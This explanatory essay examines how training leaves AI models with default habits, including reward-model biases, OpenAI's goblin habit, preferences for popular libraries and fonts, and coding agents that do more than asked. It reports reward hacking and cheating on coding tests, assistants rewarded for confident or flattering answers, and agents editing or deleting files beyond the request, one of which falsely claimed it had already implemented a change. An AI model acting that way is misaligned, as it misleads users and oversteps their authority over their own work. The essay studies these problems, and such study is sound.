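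All four reward models had learned from the same public collection of preferences, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the biases there. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons where only one of the answers had a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, close to chance. Yet across the five features, the reward models' choices on the test pairs correlated with the presence of the feature at +0.36 on average, while human choices correlated at −0.12. The reward models seem to have turned slight regularities in the data into strong rules even before the assistant's own training, which magnifies them further.

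The tests used single questions in English, and a language model wrote the pairs, so people may react differently to jargon that arises naturally. Later work suggests that the general problem persists, though not always in the same direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. For school mathematics problems, it compared a wrong answer with a correct one of about 170 words and with a padded correct one of about 480 words. An older reward model picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had worked to remove the bias towards length, tended to score the padded answer lower, sometimes below a short wrong one.

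The study also found that reward models favour confident answers. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Between two wrong answers, all five models favoured the one that didn't hedge. Training on such scores rewards an assistant for sounding certain whether or not it is right. A baker who asks which allergens her site must list would be worse off if the assistant sounded certain about a wrong answer.

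Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length, hedging and answer order by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activations that tracked each feature and removing it. This didn't work well for flattery or for a bias towards the writing style of particular language models. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead used extra training on pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. This cut overall disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement about lists and flattery rose slightly.

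Penalising one feature that reward models overvalue can also push training towards another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this happens because these features tend to occur together. If long answers no longer earn high rewards, models may learn to agree with the user and sound confident instead. When developers don't penalise length, models can pad their text with repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases, as described in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field. For example, a model building a bakery website might include two mission statements.

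Most of these biases concern style, but *Reward Bias Substitution* also lists "inherited value orientations" among them. Developers usually build a reward model from a base model, and researchers have found that some of the base model's leanings carry over, such as a preference between agency (roughly, achievement and control) and communion (care and belonging). If they are right, a developer could hire careful raters, record their choices accurately, and still train its assistant on a score that reflects a value none of them expressed.

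### The goblin case

OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is useful because the company could examine its own training, which outsiders can't. OpenAI began investigating after complaints that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. It checked the model for verbal tics, including the words "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had run into a few of them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time.

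Mentions of the creatures returned in greater numbers with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced them to the Nerdy personality. Based on OpenAI's published figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 27 times as often as the average response, and about 78 times as often as responses without that personality.

The concentration alone doesn't prove that training was responsible. The Nerdy instruction also told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world, and that might be enough to make a model mention goblins. So OpenAI took responses from the training runs and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This result provides the independent evidence required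 for the argument from optimisation targets.

Somebody at OpenAI wanted a playful assistant, and the reward paid for playfulness partly in goblins. (Developers reward other manners deliberately too, warmth among them.)

Goblins also turned up in conversations where nobody had chosen Nerdy. An actual model uses one set of parameters for all its conversations, so a reward given in some can change its behaviour in others. The solution above doesn't capture this, because it gives every request its own optimum, and a reward that applies only when the Nerdy instruction is present changes nothing for the rest. When OpenAI tracked the words during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instruction, though from a much lower starting point without it.

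Then the habit got into the training data. Developers often reuse a model's own responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the highly scored playful responses mentioned goblins, and a model that learns from such examples becomes more likely to use the word in its next batch of responses. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, though most of those were legitimate.

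In the formula, this reuse changes the reference model. Once goblins appear in the examples, a model mentions them more often even before any reward applies, so removing the reward no longer removes the habit. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, which reduced creature mentions in GPT-5.4. It also dropped the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the data for later training. These last two steps came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which bars the model from mentioning these animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

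OpenAI inferred the spread from two curves that rose together. The cleanest test would have been a second training run without the Nerdy reward, but the post doesn't describe one. Still, the explanation fits what happened before and after the repair, and the case is strong evidence that a reward can leave a lasting default where nobody intended one.

This doesn't show that ChatGPT values goblins. Everything OpenAI reported can be explained by the word becoming more likely in places where a colourful noun would fit. There is no sign that the model steered conversations towards goblins, treated them as good, or gave up anything else for them. The habit implied no view about what anyone should do, and it did no harm beyond some mild irritation. It does meet the first of the four meanings of "carrying a value", because training rewarded it, and this is a good reason not to rely too much on that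 meaning alone.

### Why some habits spread and others stay put

A habit that spreads during training can break an agent's work. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learned to write its own software tools. Early in training, code split into several helper functions tended to pass more tests, so it earned more reward. The agent then began to write elaborate helpers everywhere, until the name it had declared for a tool no longer matched any function in the code and the tool broke. This failure was hard to predict from the reward curve alone, because the same style had accompanied correct work a few steps earlier.

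In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what determines the spread. They trained small open models to put the word "Goblin" in every answer, but only under one system prompt, then counted how often the word appeared under other prompts. They did the same for flattery, short reasoning and cheating on coding tests. The four behaviours, 15 system prompts and two models (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B) made 120 trained versions in all.

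Habits that a model learned under a bland prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while those learned under a distinctive persona were more likely to stay with that persona. Before training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their usual state. The further a prompt moved them, the more the habit learned under it was later limited to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The researchers conclude that a default persona underlies all the others, and that changing it through training changes them all.

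The theory fits the goblin habit fairly well. The Nerdy personality was distinctive, and the habit stayed mostly within it, appearing at 78 times the rate elsewhere. If OpenAI then reused the responses as general examples, without the Nerdy instruction, it would have been training the default persona, where habits spread most easily. OpenAI's post doesn't include this detail, so the explanation for the spread is partly a guess.

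The order of training also affects whether a habit stays limited to one system prompt. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model the goblin habit only under a particular system prompt, its goblin rate was 63.5 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. When they first taught the model the habit with no system prompt, the gap was 4.8 points. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, so a developer can't assume that a habit rewarded in one product setting will stay in that setting.

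Instructions are only a partial remedy. In a more serious version of the same experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests when there was no system prompt. Adding a prompt that told it to refuse them reduced acceptance from 100% to 26.2%, but the original model had accepted none. A system prompt may be enough for a quirk like the goblins, but it is safer to address more important habits during training. Zhao and colleagues did this by adding a second KL penalty, which kept the model close to a reference persona as it learned. In a reinforcement learning test, the penalty reduced the model's rate of cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

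## The preference for popular choices

The mathematics of preference training predicts that common answers will become more common, because raters' bias towards typical answers adds to the lead those answers already have. Showing that a model favours popular answers requires evidence both that it keeps giving the same answer and that many people already use that answer. Most researchers measure the first and assume the second, but a model can also repeat an answer that few people use. ChatGPT, for example, came to mention goblins frequently, although they were not popular anywhere else.

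### Libraries and languages

When someone asks for a program without naming any tools, the model chooses the libraries, the ready-made code that the program builds on. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 525 Python exercises, with three attempts at each. The models were instructed to use an outside library, but not which one. All eight used the same three libraries most often: NumPy for calculation, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 exercises whose reference solutions did not use it.

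Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, although more than 7,000 Python libraries passed 100,000 downloads in July 2025. Twist and colleagues interpret this as a lack of diversity, but the reference solutions to the same exercises used only 34 libraries. The study's comparisons between rival libraries are better evidence. The models used pandas in 58% of the exercises and never used Polars, a newer library that does similar work, even though Polars was gaining stars on the code-sharing site GitHub twice as fast. For a web server project, 88% of responses used Flask (released in 2010) and 9% used FastAPI (2018). However, stars work much like bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use, and training data can't reflect popularity gained after it was collected.

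Newer models still tend to converge on the same tools, but not always the long-established ones. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests, such as "how do i deploy this?", in four starter projects. The agent chose GitHub Actions, which tests and releases code automatically, in 152 of 162 picks in its category. It chose Stripe in 64 of 70 picks for payments, and shadcn/ui, a set of ready-made buttons and forms, in 64 of 71. But Redux, a well-established library for keeping track of an app's data, was never its first choice in 88 picks, while the newer Zustand was its choice in 57. It chose the testing tool Vitest 101 times and the older Jest 7 times.

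The agent's most common choice was to write the component itself instead of using a product, which it did in 12% of the responses with a clear pick. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Amplifying's follow-up on a newer Claude model, reports that this share has since reached 21.4%. So current coding agents have a small set of favourites, only some of which are market leaders, and don't simply pick whatever is most popular.

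Ong and Vikati say they can't tell whether a tool picked 90% of the time is better or just appears more often in the training data. The preference seems to come from the model, not the product around it. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) cites their finding that recommended libraries shift when a Claude Code release brings a new model, but not when it changes only the surrounding software. Amplifying also reports that the same questions led to different tools when asked in English and in Chinese. Two bakers with identical needs could get websites built with different tools because one of them wrote in Chinese.

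Some defaults are the same across companies. *Precedent or Intent?*, a study from October 2026, tested two Claude models and two OpenAI models on six pairs of coding conventions, such as whether to give records whole-number IDs. In projects that contained no example of either convention, the models chose the same convention from each pair in 359 of 360 runs.

### Web pages that look alike

Anthropic's November 2025 blog post *Improving frontend design through Skills* says that a model asked for a landing page without guidance will almost always produce the Inter font, a purple gradient on a white background and very little animation. The post calls the cause "distributional convergence". Safe designs that work everywhere and offend nobody dominate the web pages in the training data, and a model without other directions produces something typical of that data.

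This explains Inter better than it explains the gradient. Most websites surely never had a purple gradient, so something else probably contributed, perhaps the raters' taste or a fashion in the templates programmers share. The post gives examples but no counts, so it can't settle the question.

According to Anthropic, Claude's designs improve as soon as somebody tells it to avoid the fonts Inter and Roboto. But Claude then tends to settle on Space Grotesk, which the post's longest sample prompt also warns against. Another of the post's sample prompts recommends Space Grotesk, so instructions like these may have helped to create the new habit. People who copy a published prompt to make their designs distinctive will also end up with designs similar to one another's.

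Anthropic has also instructed Claude to favour React, Tailwind CSS and shadcn/ui when it builds more complex pages in the chat app. This product decision matches an existing habit of the model, since Claude Code chose Tailwind for 68% of styling requests and shadcn/ui for 90% of interface components in Ong and Vikati's survey.

### Writing

Researchers usually measure how similar texts are by turning each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. Texts with similar content score close to 1. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from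 companies in different countries, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases.

Jiang and colleagues compare these scores with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, though they note in their revised paper that this is only a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data for a stricter comparison, with pairs of responses to one request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical pair still scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same language at about the same length. These factors don't explain all of it, because the pairs in the original study scored above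 0.8 two to three times as often.

The best-known example in the dispute is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups of responses, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the 750 responses mentioned a river, and the other comparisons used many images, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Of the original responses they could obtain, which came from 43 open models, 90.2% mentioned a river. Responses about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

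People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may reflect what people write. Neither paper establishes how often people would choose the river, which has become difficult to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected most of the submissions came from language models.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) includes the human comparison that is missing here. It asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, and the rest wrote without suggestions. The study concludes that the suggestions moved people's writing towards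 Western styles.

The researchers considered telling GPT-4o to sound American but didn't, because in a preliminary check its suggestions were Western with or without the instruction. The suggestions became Indian once the writer's own text had given an Indian context. The groups were small, and 85% of the Indian participants had a degree, so the effect could be larger or smaller among other people. The result also shows that what counts as popular depends on the population. India has about four times as many people as the United States, so the Western suggestions can't reflect what most people eat or celebrate. They more likely reflect who wrote most of the text the model learned from.

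### Images

Developers often train image models with a reward model that scores how attractive a picture is. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) scored famous paintings with several of these reward models in *Position*, a paper arguing that universal aesthetic standards narrow artistic expression. One of them, HPSv3, gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while typical polished AI images get between 10 and 15. About 10,000 real artworks also scored significantly lower than AI-generated images.

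Most of these reward models learned from AI-generated images and photographs, so they may just be unreliable on paintings. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause matters little, because a developer who trains on such scores will discourage low-scoring styles. This is a fair point about the effects, but it doesn't show that the reward models learned a bias against Expressionism. Guo and colleagues' experiment with generated images, discussed below, is more informative.

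### The case for the popular option

A good engineer would often make the same choices. A widely used library is likely to have people fixing its bugs, and if something breaks, somebody has probably asked about it online. Twist and colleagues add that familiar tools make code easier to read, more likely to run and more compatible with other software. A model has probably also seen more examples of a popular library, so it should make fewer mistakes with it. If the baker's nephew takes over her website next year, he is more likely to know Stripe than a little-known payment system.

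Popularity can itself make a choice better. When many shops use a payment service, customers recognise it and hesitate less before entering a card number. A shop that adopts the service once it is popular therefore gets a benefit that the first shop to use it didn't.

Twist and colleagues, however, warn that non-experts may trust a model's choice without checking it and end up with outdated or insecure software. Newer tools also have trouble finding users if models don't suggest them. For images, Guo and colleagues object that models serve "an imaginary, abstract person" built from everybody's average taste. They accept that a system can reasonably follow general preferences by default, as long as it follows a user's own wishes once they are specified. Their objection is therefore mainly to models that keep following popular preferences after a user has asked for something else.

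Both sides could be right about different choices, because there can be different reasons for choosing a popular option. An engineer may choose Flask because she values reliability and treats popularity as a sign that a framework is well maintained. A model may choose it only because the word "Flask" often follows requests for a Python web framework, and a ranking by likelihood is not a value. The engineer and the model make the same choice as long as the popular option is also the good one.

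### When the popular option is worse

To tell them apart, you can give the model a task where the popular option is the worse one and see whether it still chooses it. A careful version of this worse-option test would go as follows:

1. Give the model an open request many times to find its default.
2. Change the task so that the default becomes a bad choice by a standard fixed in advance, without naming any alternative.
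3. In a separate conversation, ask the model which option suits the changed task best.
4. Count how often the model still uses the default when it does the work.

If the default disappears, the model was responding to features of the task. If the default stays while the model's own advice favours something else, a lack of knowledge can't explain the choice, and habit is the most likely explanation. If the advice also favours the default, the model may just be wrong about the facts.

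In the bakery example, a tester could add that most customers have old phones and a weak signal, and that the baker will change the prices herself in a text editor. A heavy JavaScript framework would then be a poor choice. If an agent still used one in 18 of 20 attempts, after recommending plain HTML when asked, its preference for the framework would be hard to justify on engineering grounds.

Twist and colleagues ran a similar test on programming languages. They described five projects for which programmers usually consider Python too slow or otherwise unsuitable, including a trading platform that has to react very fast and a system-level application. They asked each of eight models for the initial code 100 times per project. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. For the trading platform, seven of the eight models used it most. No model used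 Rust, a language designed for speed and safe handling of memory.

They then asked the same models to list the best languages for each project. The language at the top of the list matched the model's most-used language in only 7 of the 40 combinations, and some lists left Python out altogether. The models could evidently name better options, so ignorance isn't enough to explain the result. Writing code and giving advice about it probably draw on different patterns in the training data. People often praise Rust when comparing languages online, but the example code posted there is often in Python.

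Python can be defended as a response to "Write the initial code", since many programmers would prototype a trading platform in Python before rewriting the critical parts in a faster language. The result also varied between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the trading platform in Java 63% of the time, in C++ 30% and in Python only 7%. All eight models are at least two generations old, so the 58% figure is little evidence about current agents, but it does show that models can default to a popular choice even when the task counts against it.

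The closest test of current agents is the other half of *Precedent or Intent?*. When all the existing code in a project used the convention opposite to their defaults, the same agents that had agreed on those defaults followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials. Their defaults were the worse option here because mixing conventions makes a program harder to maintain. *Precedent or Intent?* points out that preferences measured in an empty project don't necessarily predict what an agent will do in an existing one.

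This helps anyone with an existing website, but it doesn't prove that the agents weigh reasons. An agent that just copies the most common choice would behave the same way, using what is common on the internet when the project is empty and what is common in the project when it isn't. To distinguish the two, a test would need surrounding code that uses a convention that is bad for the task, so that copying and good judgement lead to different answers.

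Ong and Vikati's survey offers some indirect evidence that Claude Code uses judgement. For hosting, it always chose Vercel for the two JavaScript web projects but chose Railway 82% of the time for the Python project. In 136 of the 2,430 responses, it asked a question instead of picking a tool. For instance, it might ask how many background jobs the user expected to run before setting them up. A fixed preference for one product wouldn't produce either result, but the usual choice wasn't clearly worse in either case.

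Guo and colleagues' experiment on images is the strictest of these tests, because the user's request explicitly ruled out the popular option. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model rewrite them to ask for things that raters normally mark down, such as dim light, clashing colours, blur or a mood of anxiety. Each image model drew one picture from the ordinary caption and one from the rewritten version. A judge, which agreed closely with human ratings, then chose the picture that better fitted the rewritten caption.

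DanceFlux is the image model Flux Dev with extra training towards an attractiveness score. About 64% of the time, its picture for an unusual caption fitted that caption no better than its ordinary picture did. It did significantly worse than Flux Dev, which suggests that the extra training was the cause. Flux Krea did best of the Flux models, even though its makers had trained it towards their own taste. Google's Nano Banana also followed the unusual captions well, so a model can produce conventionally attractive pictures and still make an ugly one on request.

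The reward model HPSv3 also did badly. When given the unusual caption and both pictures, it picked the right picture only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. BLIP, an older model trained to match pictures with text rather than to judge beauty, was right 97% of the time, so the captions weren't too hard to understand. Other reward models did much better, with PickScore right 85% of the time, so training on human taste doesn't always lead to this failure.

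DanceFlux's behaviour is arguably no longer a default, because the model may have partly lost the ability to make an unattractive picture. This is worse than a default for users who want one, because better instructions won't help them much.

Together, the tests support the conclusion that some older code models and some heavily trained image models have a stable preference for popular options. They don't support the same conclusion about the conventions that current coding agents use, and none of them shows that a model regards popularity as good. These defaults carry a value most clearly by serving some people's interests over others'. How much that matters depends on how many people get the same default.

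### One baker and a million bakers

A choice can be right for each user and still have bad effects when everybody gets it. Suppose that any payment library has a 2% chance of a serious security flaw in a given year, and that a million small shops need one. If they all use the same library, then in about one year in fifty all million are exposed at once. If they divide themselves equally among ten libraries, a flaw exposes 100,000 shops at a time, and a year in which all million are exposed practically never comes. The average number of exposed shops is 20,000 a year either way, and so is each baker's own risk of 2%. No baker has a reason to choose differently, though a bank or a government would much prefer the second arrangement. (The sums assume that all the libraries are equally safe. A popular library may have more people looking for flaws, and in that case using it everywhere could reduce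 the total.)

With appearance, the individual user loses too. A purple gradient is a good background for one bakery's website, but once thousands of sites have it, visitors recognize the page as machine-made and, according to Anthropic's post, dismiss it. The same design then fails at part of its purpose, which was to distinguish the bakery from other businesses.

Someone writing an email about Diwali can accept a suggested phrase to save a few seconds, or dismiss it. But if millions of people accept such phrases, there will be less Indian English for people to read and for the next model to train on. Jiang and colleagues worry about this kind of long-term effect on how people think and write. As Schaeffer and colleagues argue, however, demonstrating it would require showing that the models' output is less varied than the human writing it replaces, and nobody has yet shown this for open-ended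 requests in general.

Users can undo some of the sameness by asking. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, prompts that asked for startling images or told the model to avoid the obvious metaphor reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a labelling model could classify, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. Companies can add such wording automatically, although users don't always need variety.

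Twist and colleagues also fear a vicious circle, in which models recommend popular libraries, people publish the resulting code, and new models learn from it that these libraries are even more popular. Their study didn't measure this, and the 2026 surveys show that newer tools can still overtake established ones. In JavaScript projects, Claude Fable now picks Drizzle, a tool for working with databases, over its older rival Prisma by 13 to 1.

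A change in a model's defaults can move many users from one product to another at once. LaunchDarkly sells feature flags, which are switches that let a company turn on part of a program for only some of its users. In Ong and Vikati's survey of February 2026, it received 17 of the 80 picks in that category. In the later survey of Claude Fable, it received none, and its rival PostHog led the category.

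## How models organise work when nobody tells them how

Models have default ways of organising their work, as well as default choices of libraries, fonts and metaphors. Suppose the baker asks a coding agent why her menu page loads slowly. The agent may answer under four headings and add a summary. It may also edit the page and compress every photograph on the site, although she only asked a question. If the product lets it start other agents, it may give the photographs to one and the testing to another.

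"Self-organisation" can describe all of these habits, but evidence about one tells us little about the others. Unwanted headings make the baker scroll more, while unrequested changes to her files can break her site. The causes may differ too. A model may be imitating how people write and work, its training may have rewarded it for finishing long tasks, or the experiment may have prompted the behaviour that the researchers observed.

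### Headings, lists and summaries

Much of the structure in ordinary answers probably comes from raters' preference for lists, which reward models have learned. It is harder to know what a model does when there is nothing to structure. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, had 16 open-weight models continue 36 short openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or a bare punctuation mark, and collected 256,000 texts.

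The texts covered a wide range of subjects, but the most common subjects differed between model families. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time. Llama's texts were more often literary, and DeepSeek wrote about religion more than the others did. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, although nobody had requested that format. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's training data contained many exams.

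The evidence on other kinds of formatting is thinner. In 6.8% of the texts, the model got stuck repeating a phrase. GPT-OSS usually repeated a piece of formatting. An empty code block, a marker for truncated text and the opening word "Below" made up 59.5% of its repeated phrases, but were almost absent from the other families. Texts that break down this way are weak evidence about normal answers, but the difference between families suggests that imitation of human writing in general doesn't fully explain the formatting.

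Kwon and Zou had left out the chat template, the hidden markup that separates the user's message from the model's reply, and this greatly affected the results. With the template, models often responded to an empty opening by asking what the user wanted to discuss. The template also narrowed the range of metaphors for time discussed earlier. Without it, the same models used not only rivers and weavers but also mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. So some of what looks like a model's own taste appears only when the model is writing as an assistant.

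*Default Identities*, a 2026 study, uses "self-organization" in yet another sense, to mean stable patterns of ethical vocabulary. It asked 17 models from eight companies five philosophical questions, with no system prompt or earlier conversation, and collected 2,550 responses. The study sorts these patterns into seven types, from flat denial of inner states to warm engagement. Grok 4.1 never used the words "autonomy", "dignity" or "care" in 300 responses and used the language of its company's mission instead. GPT-5.1 sometimes combined flourishing, autonomy and dignity in one response, which no other model did, including its successor.

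The study is on Zenodo, a repository that accepts work without peer review, and its record lists no journal. The word counts are easy to check because the raw responses are public. But the study used only five questions, all philosophical, so the patterns may not extend to requests for a website. They also concern what models say about ethics more than how they organise work.

### Agents with nothing to do

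In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested whether models plan work of their own. He ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a loop, three times each, for ten cycles per run. After each cycle, the software restarted the agent with its previous notes. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but made no suggestions.

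In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, moved on to a new search algorithm based on "negative pheromones", and wrote a Python simulation to test it. It couldn't run the code, so it went through the program step by step in text and listed four bugs. In four other runs, the agent ran experiments on itself, such as trying to predict its own next action, which it got wrong. In the remaining seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

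GPT-5 and o3 built projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in all three of its runs. Szeider calls this behaviour deterministic, but three runs per model are too few to support that. By the formula Richter and Papadakis used for repeated programs, the chance that the next run would differ could still be as high as 63% after three matching runs. Szeider also set the models' randomness very low, which makes repeated runs more alike. Low randomness can't fully explain the consistency, however, because Grok 4 ran with randomness at zero and still produced a project, a self-experiment and a philosophical inquiry.

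The instructions make the results harder to interpret. They told each agent that it had no task and could do what it wanted, but also that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and "must proactively choose what to explore". A template for reflection and planning carried each cycle's notes into the next. Szeider reports that all the agents developed loops of reflecting and planning, and suggests that this may be a fundamental pattern, but it is at least as likely that they were filling in the template.

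The set-up doesn't explain the differences between models as easily, because all six received the same instructions. Szeider attributes the behaviour mainly to training on human text, and adds that training seems to have biased GPT-5 and o3 towards completing tasks. Such a bias would explain the differences better, since all the companies train on large amounts of human writing. But the study doesn't compare versions of GPT-5 from before and after training on long tasks, so it can't test this.

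In Kwon and Zou's experiment with the chat template, a model in a conversation often asked the user what to do when it was given no task. Szeider's agents could also ask the operator, but their instructions required them to initiate all activity themselves. Whether a model waits for a task or invents one therefore depends partly on what it has been told about its situation. Even the agents that invented projects stayed within their bounds, and none requested more capabilities.

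### Doing more than was asked

Agents sometimes do more than they were asked to do. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer had objected to something the agent did. In 10.2% of these episodes, the agent had gone beyond the request. Two common forms were treating a question as permission to change the code and taking a small task as a reason to add infrastructure nobody had asked for.

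These figures don't measure how often agents do too much, because a developer who liked the extra work wouldn't complain, and one who quietly deleted it would leave no trace in the conversation. In 39% of overreach cases, the agent had also misread what the developer wanted, so some of the apparent initiative was misunderstanding. Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints became less frequent overall, and a smaller share of them involved overreach.

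Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested newer models on questions like the baker's. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model take the user's place, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Although nobody requested a change, Moonshot's Kimi K3 created, edited or deleted files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

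In one session the simulated user asked how feasible something was, and DeepSeek replied that it was fully feasible and that it had already implemented it. In another session, Kimi wrote in its reasoning that the message was a question but "might be inviting a solution", and then edited the file.

An AI judge counted the edits, and a person who checked ten of its verdicts agreed with seven. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or documentation, which the test's rules counted as edits but the person didn't consider real changes. Without those changes, the rates would be lower, perhaps by nearly half. The choice of sessions may also have raised the rates. In every session an agent had written all the code, so the earlier conversation probably hadn't led anyone to expect a plain answer. If a user has spent an hour asking for changes, "why is this slow?" may well be a request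 to make it faster.

Models could also learn this habit by imitating replies on programming forums, where people who ask why their code is slow often get a faster version. The asker then decides whether to use it, but an agent with access to the files can apply it immediately.

The idea that rewards cause overreach is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. According to Lim and Neo, Moonshot has reported "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3, with training on long tasks as the suspected cause. Such training could have this effect because an agent that stops to ask during a long exercise may never finish it, and a test that only checks whether the program works doesn't penalise extra changes. Tang and colleagues similarly suggest that current rewards may favour working code and a finished task because restraint is harder to measure. However, they were explaining why agents' violations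 of explicit instructions were growing as a share of complaints. Overreach was falling as a share of complaints over the same period.

The best evidence concerns the set-up and comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In a typical scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a company's passwords. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Qu and colleagues built 500 such scenarios, each designed to catch an agent that does too much, and ran four coding products on them about 7,500 times in total.

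Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios when the request lacked a paragraph on what the user had authorised, and in none when the paragraph was included. The software around the model made an even larger difference. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had overstepping rates of 0.2% to 4.5%, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the product.

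Because every scenario contained a trap, these rates are much higher than a user should expect in ordinary use. Comparing them still shows that doing too much is often a default in the strict sense, since it largely disappears once somebody states the limits. The rates also differ by up to 15.9 percentage points between models in the same product. But a company that wants its agent to do less can apparently achieve much of this by changing when the product stops to ask the user, without retraining the model.

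### Roles and customs among agents

Agents that work together have to divide the work. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared ways of doing this in more than 20,000 runs, with groups of 4 to 256 agents. In the best-performing arrangement, the agents took turns in a fixed order. Each one saw what the earlier agents had finished, chose its own role, and could decline to take part.

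Eight agents came up with 5,006 different names for their roles during the experiment. Groups of 64 produced 5,010, so the variety seems to have come from the tasks rather than the size of the group. In the larger groups, 54% of the names appeared only once. The agents kept their hierarchies to at most two levels, and some withdrew when they had little to add. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined 8.6% of the time, against 0.8% for GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model.

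Dochkina describes the roles as emergent, and the agents did choose their own. But Dochkina instructed them to choose a role, with the option to decline, so the agents supplied the content of the roles but not the idea of having them. Counting the names also exaggerates the variety if slightly different titles describe the same job. Imitation is a likely source of the names, because human writing about teams is full of job titles. The agents received no training for the experiment, and it wasn't designed to test whether earlier rewards played a part.

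Some outside structure helped. Agents that took turns in a fixed order scored 14% higher than agents given roles by a central coordinator, and 44% higher than agents that all decided at once and tended to duplicate one another's roles. However, the tasks were artificial and AI models did the scoring, so the exact margins may not carry over to real work.

Dividing work among agents can also create more of it. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes code, another reviews it and a third criticises the review. The task was to add one option to a function in an astronomy library. A single agent did this in 24 lines and passed the tests. In the group, the reviewer raised a case that the task didn't mention, the critic accepted it, and the first agent wrote code for it. The resulting 32 lines failed the tests. This is one example, but as in human committees, an agent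 whose job is to find omissions will usually find one.

Whether agents develop shared customs is more disputed. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, a paper first posted in 2024, examined whether conventions arise in groups of simulated agents without anyone imposing them, and how large a minority it takes to change one. Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit and meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and gave researchers a much bigger and messier setting to study.

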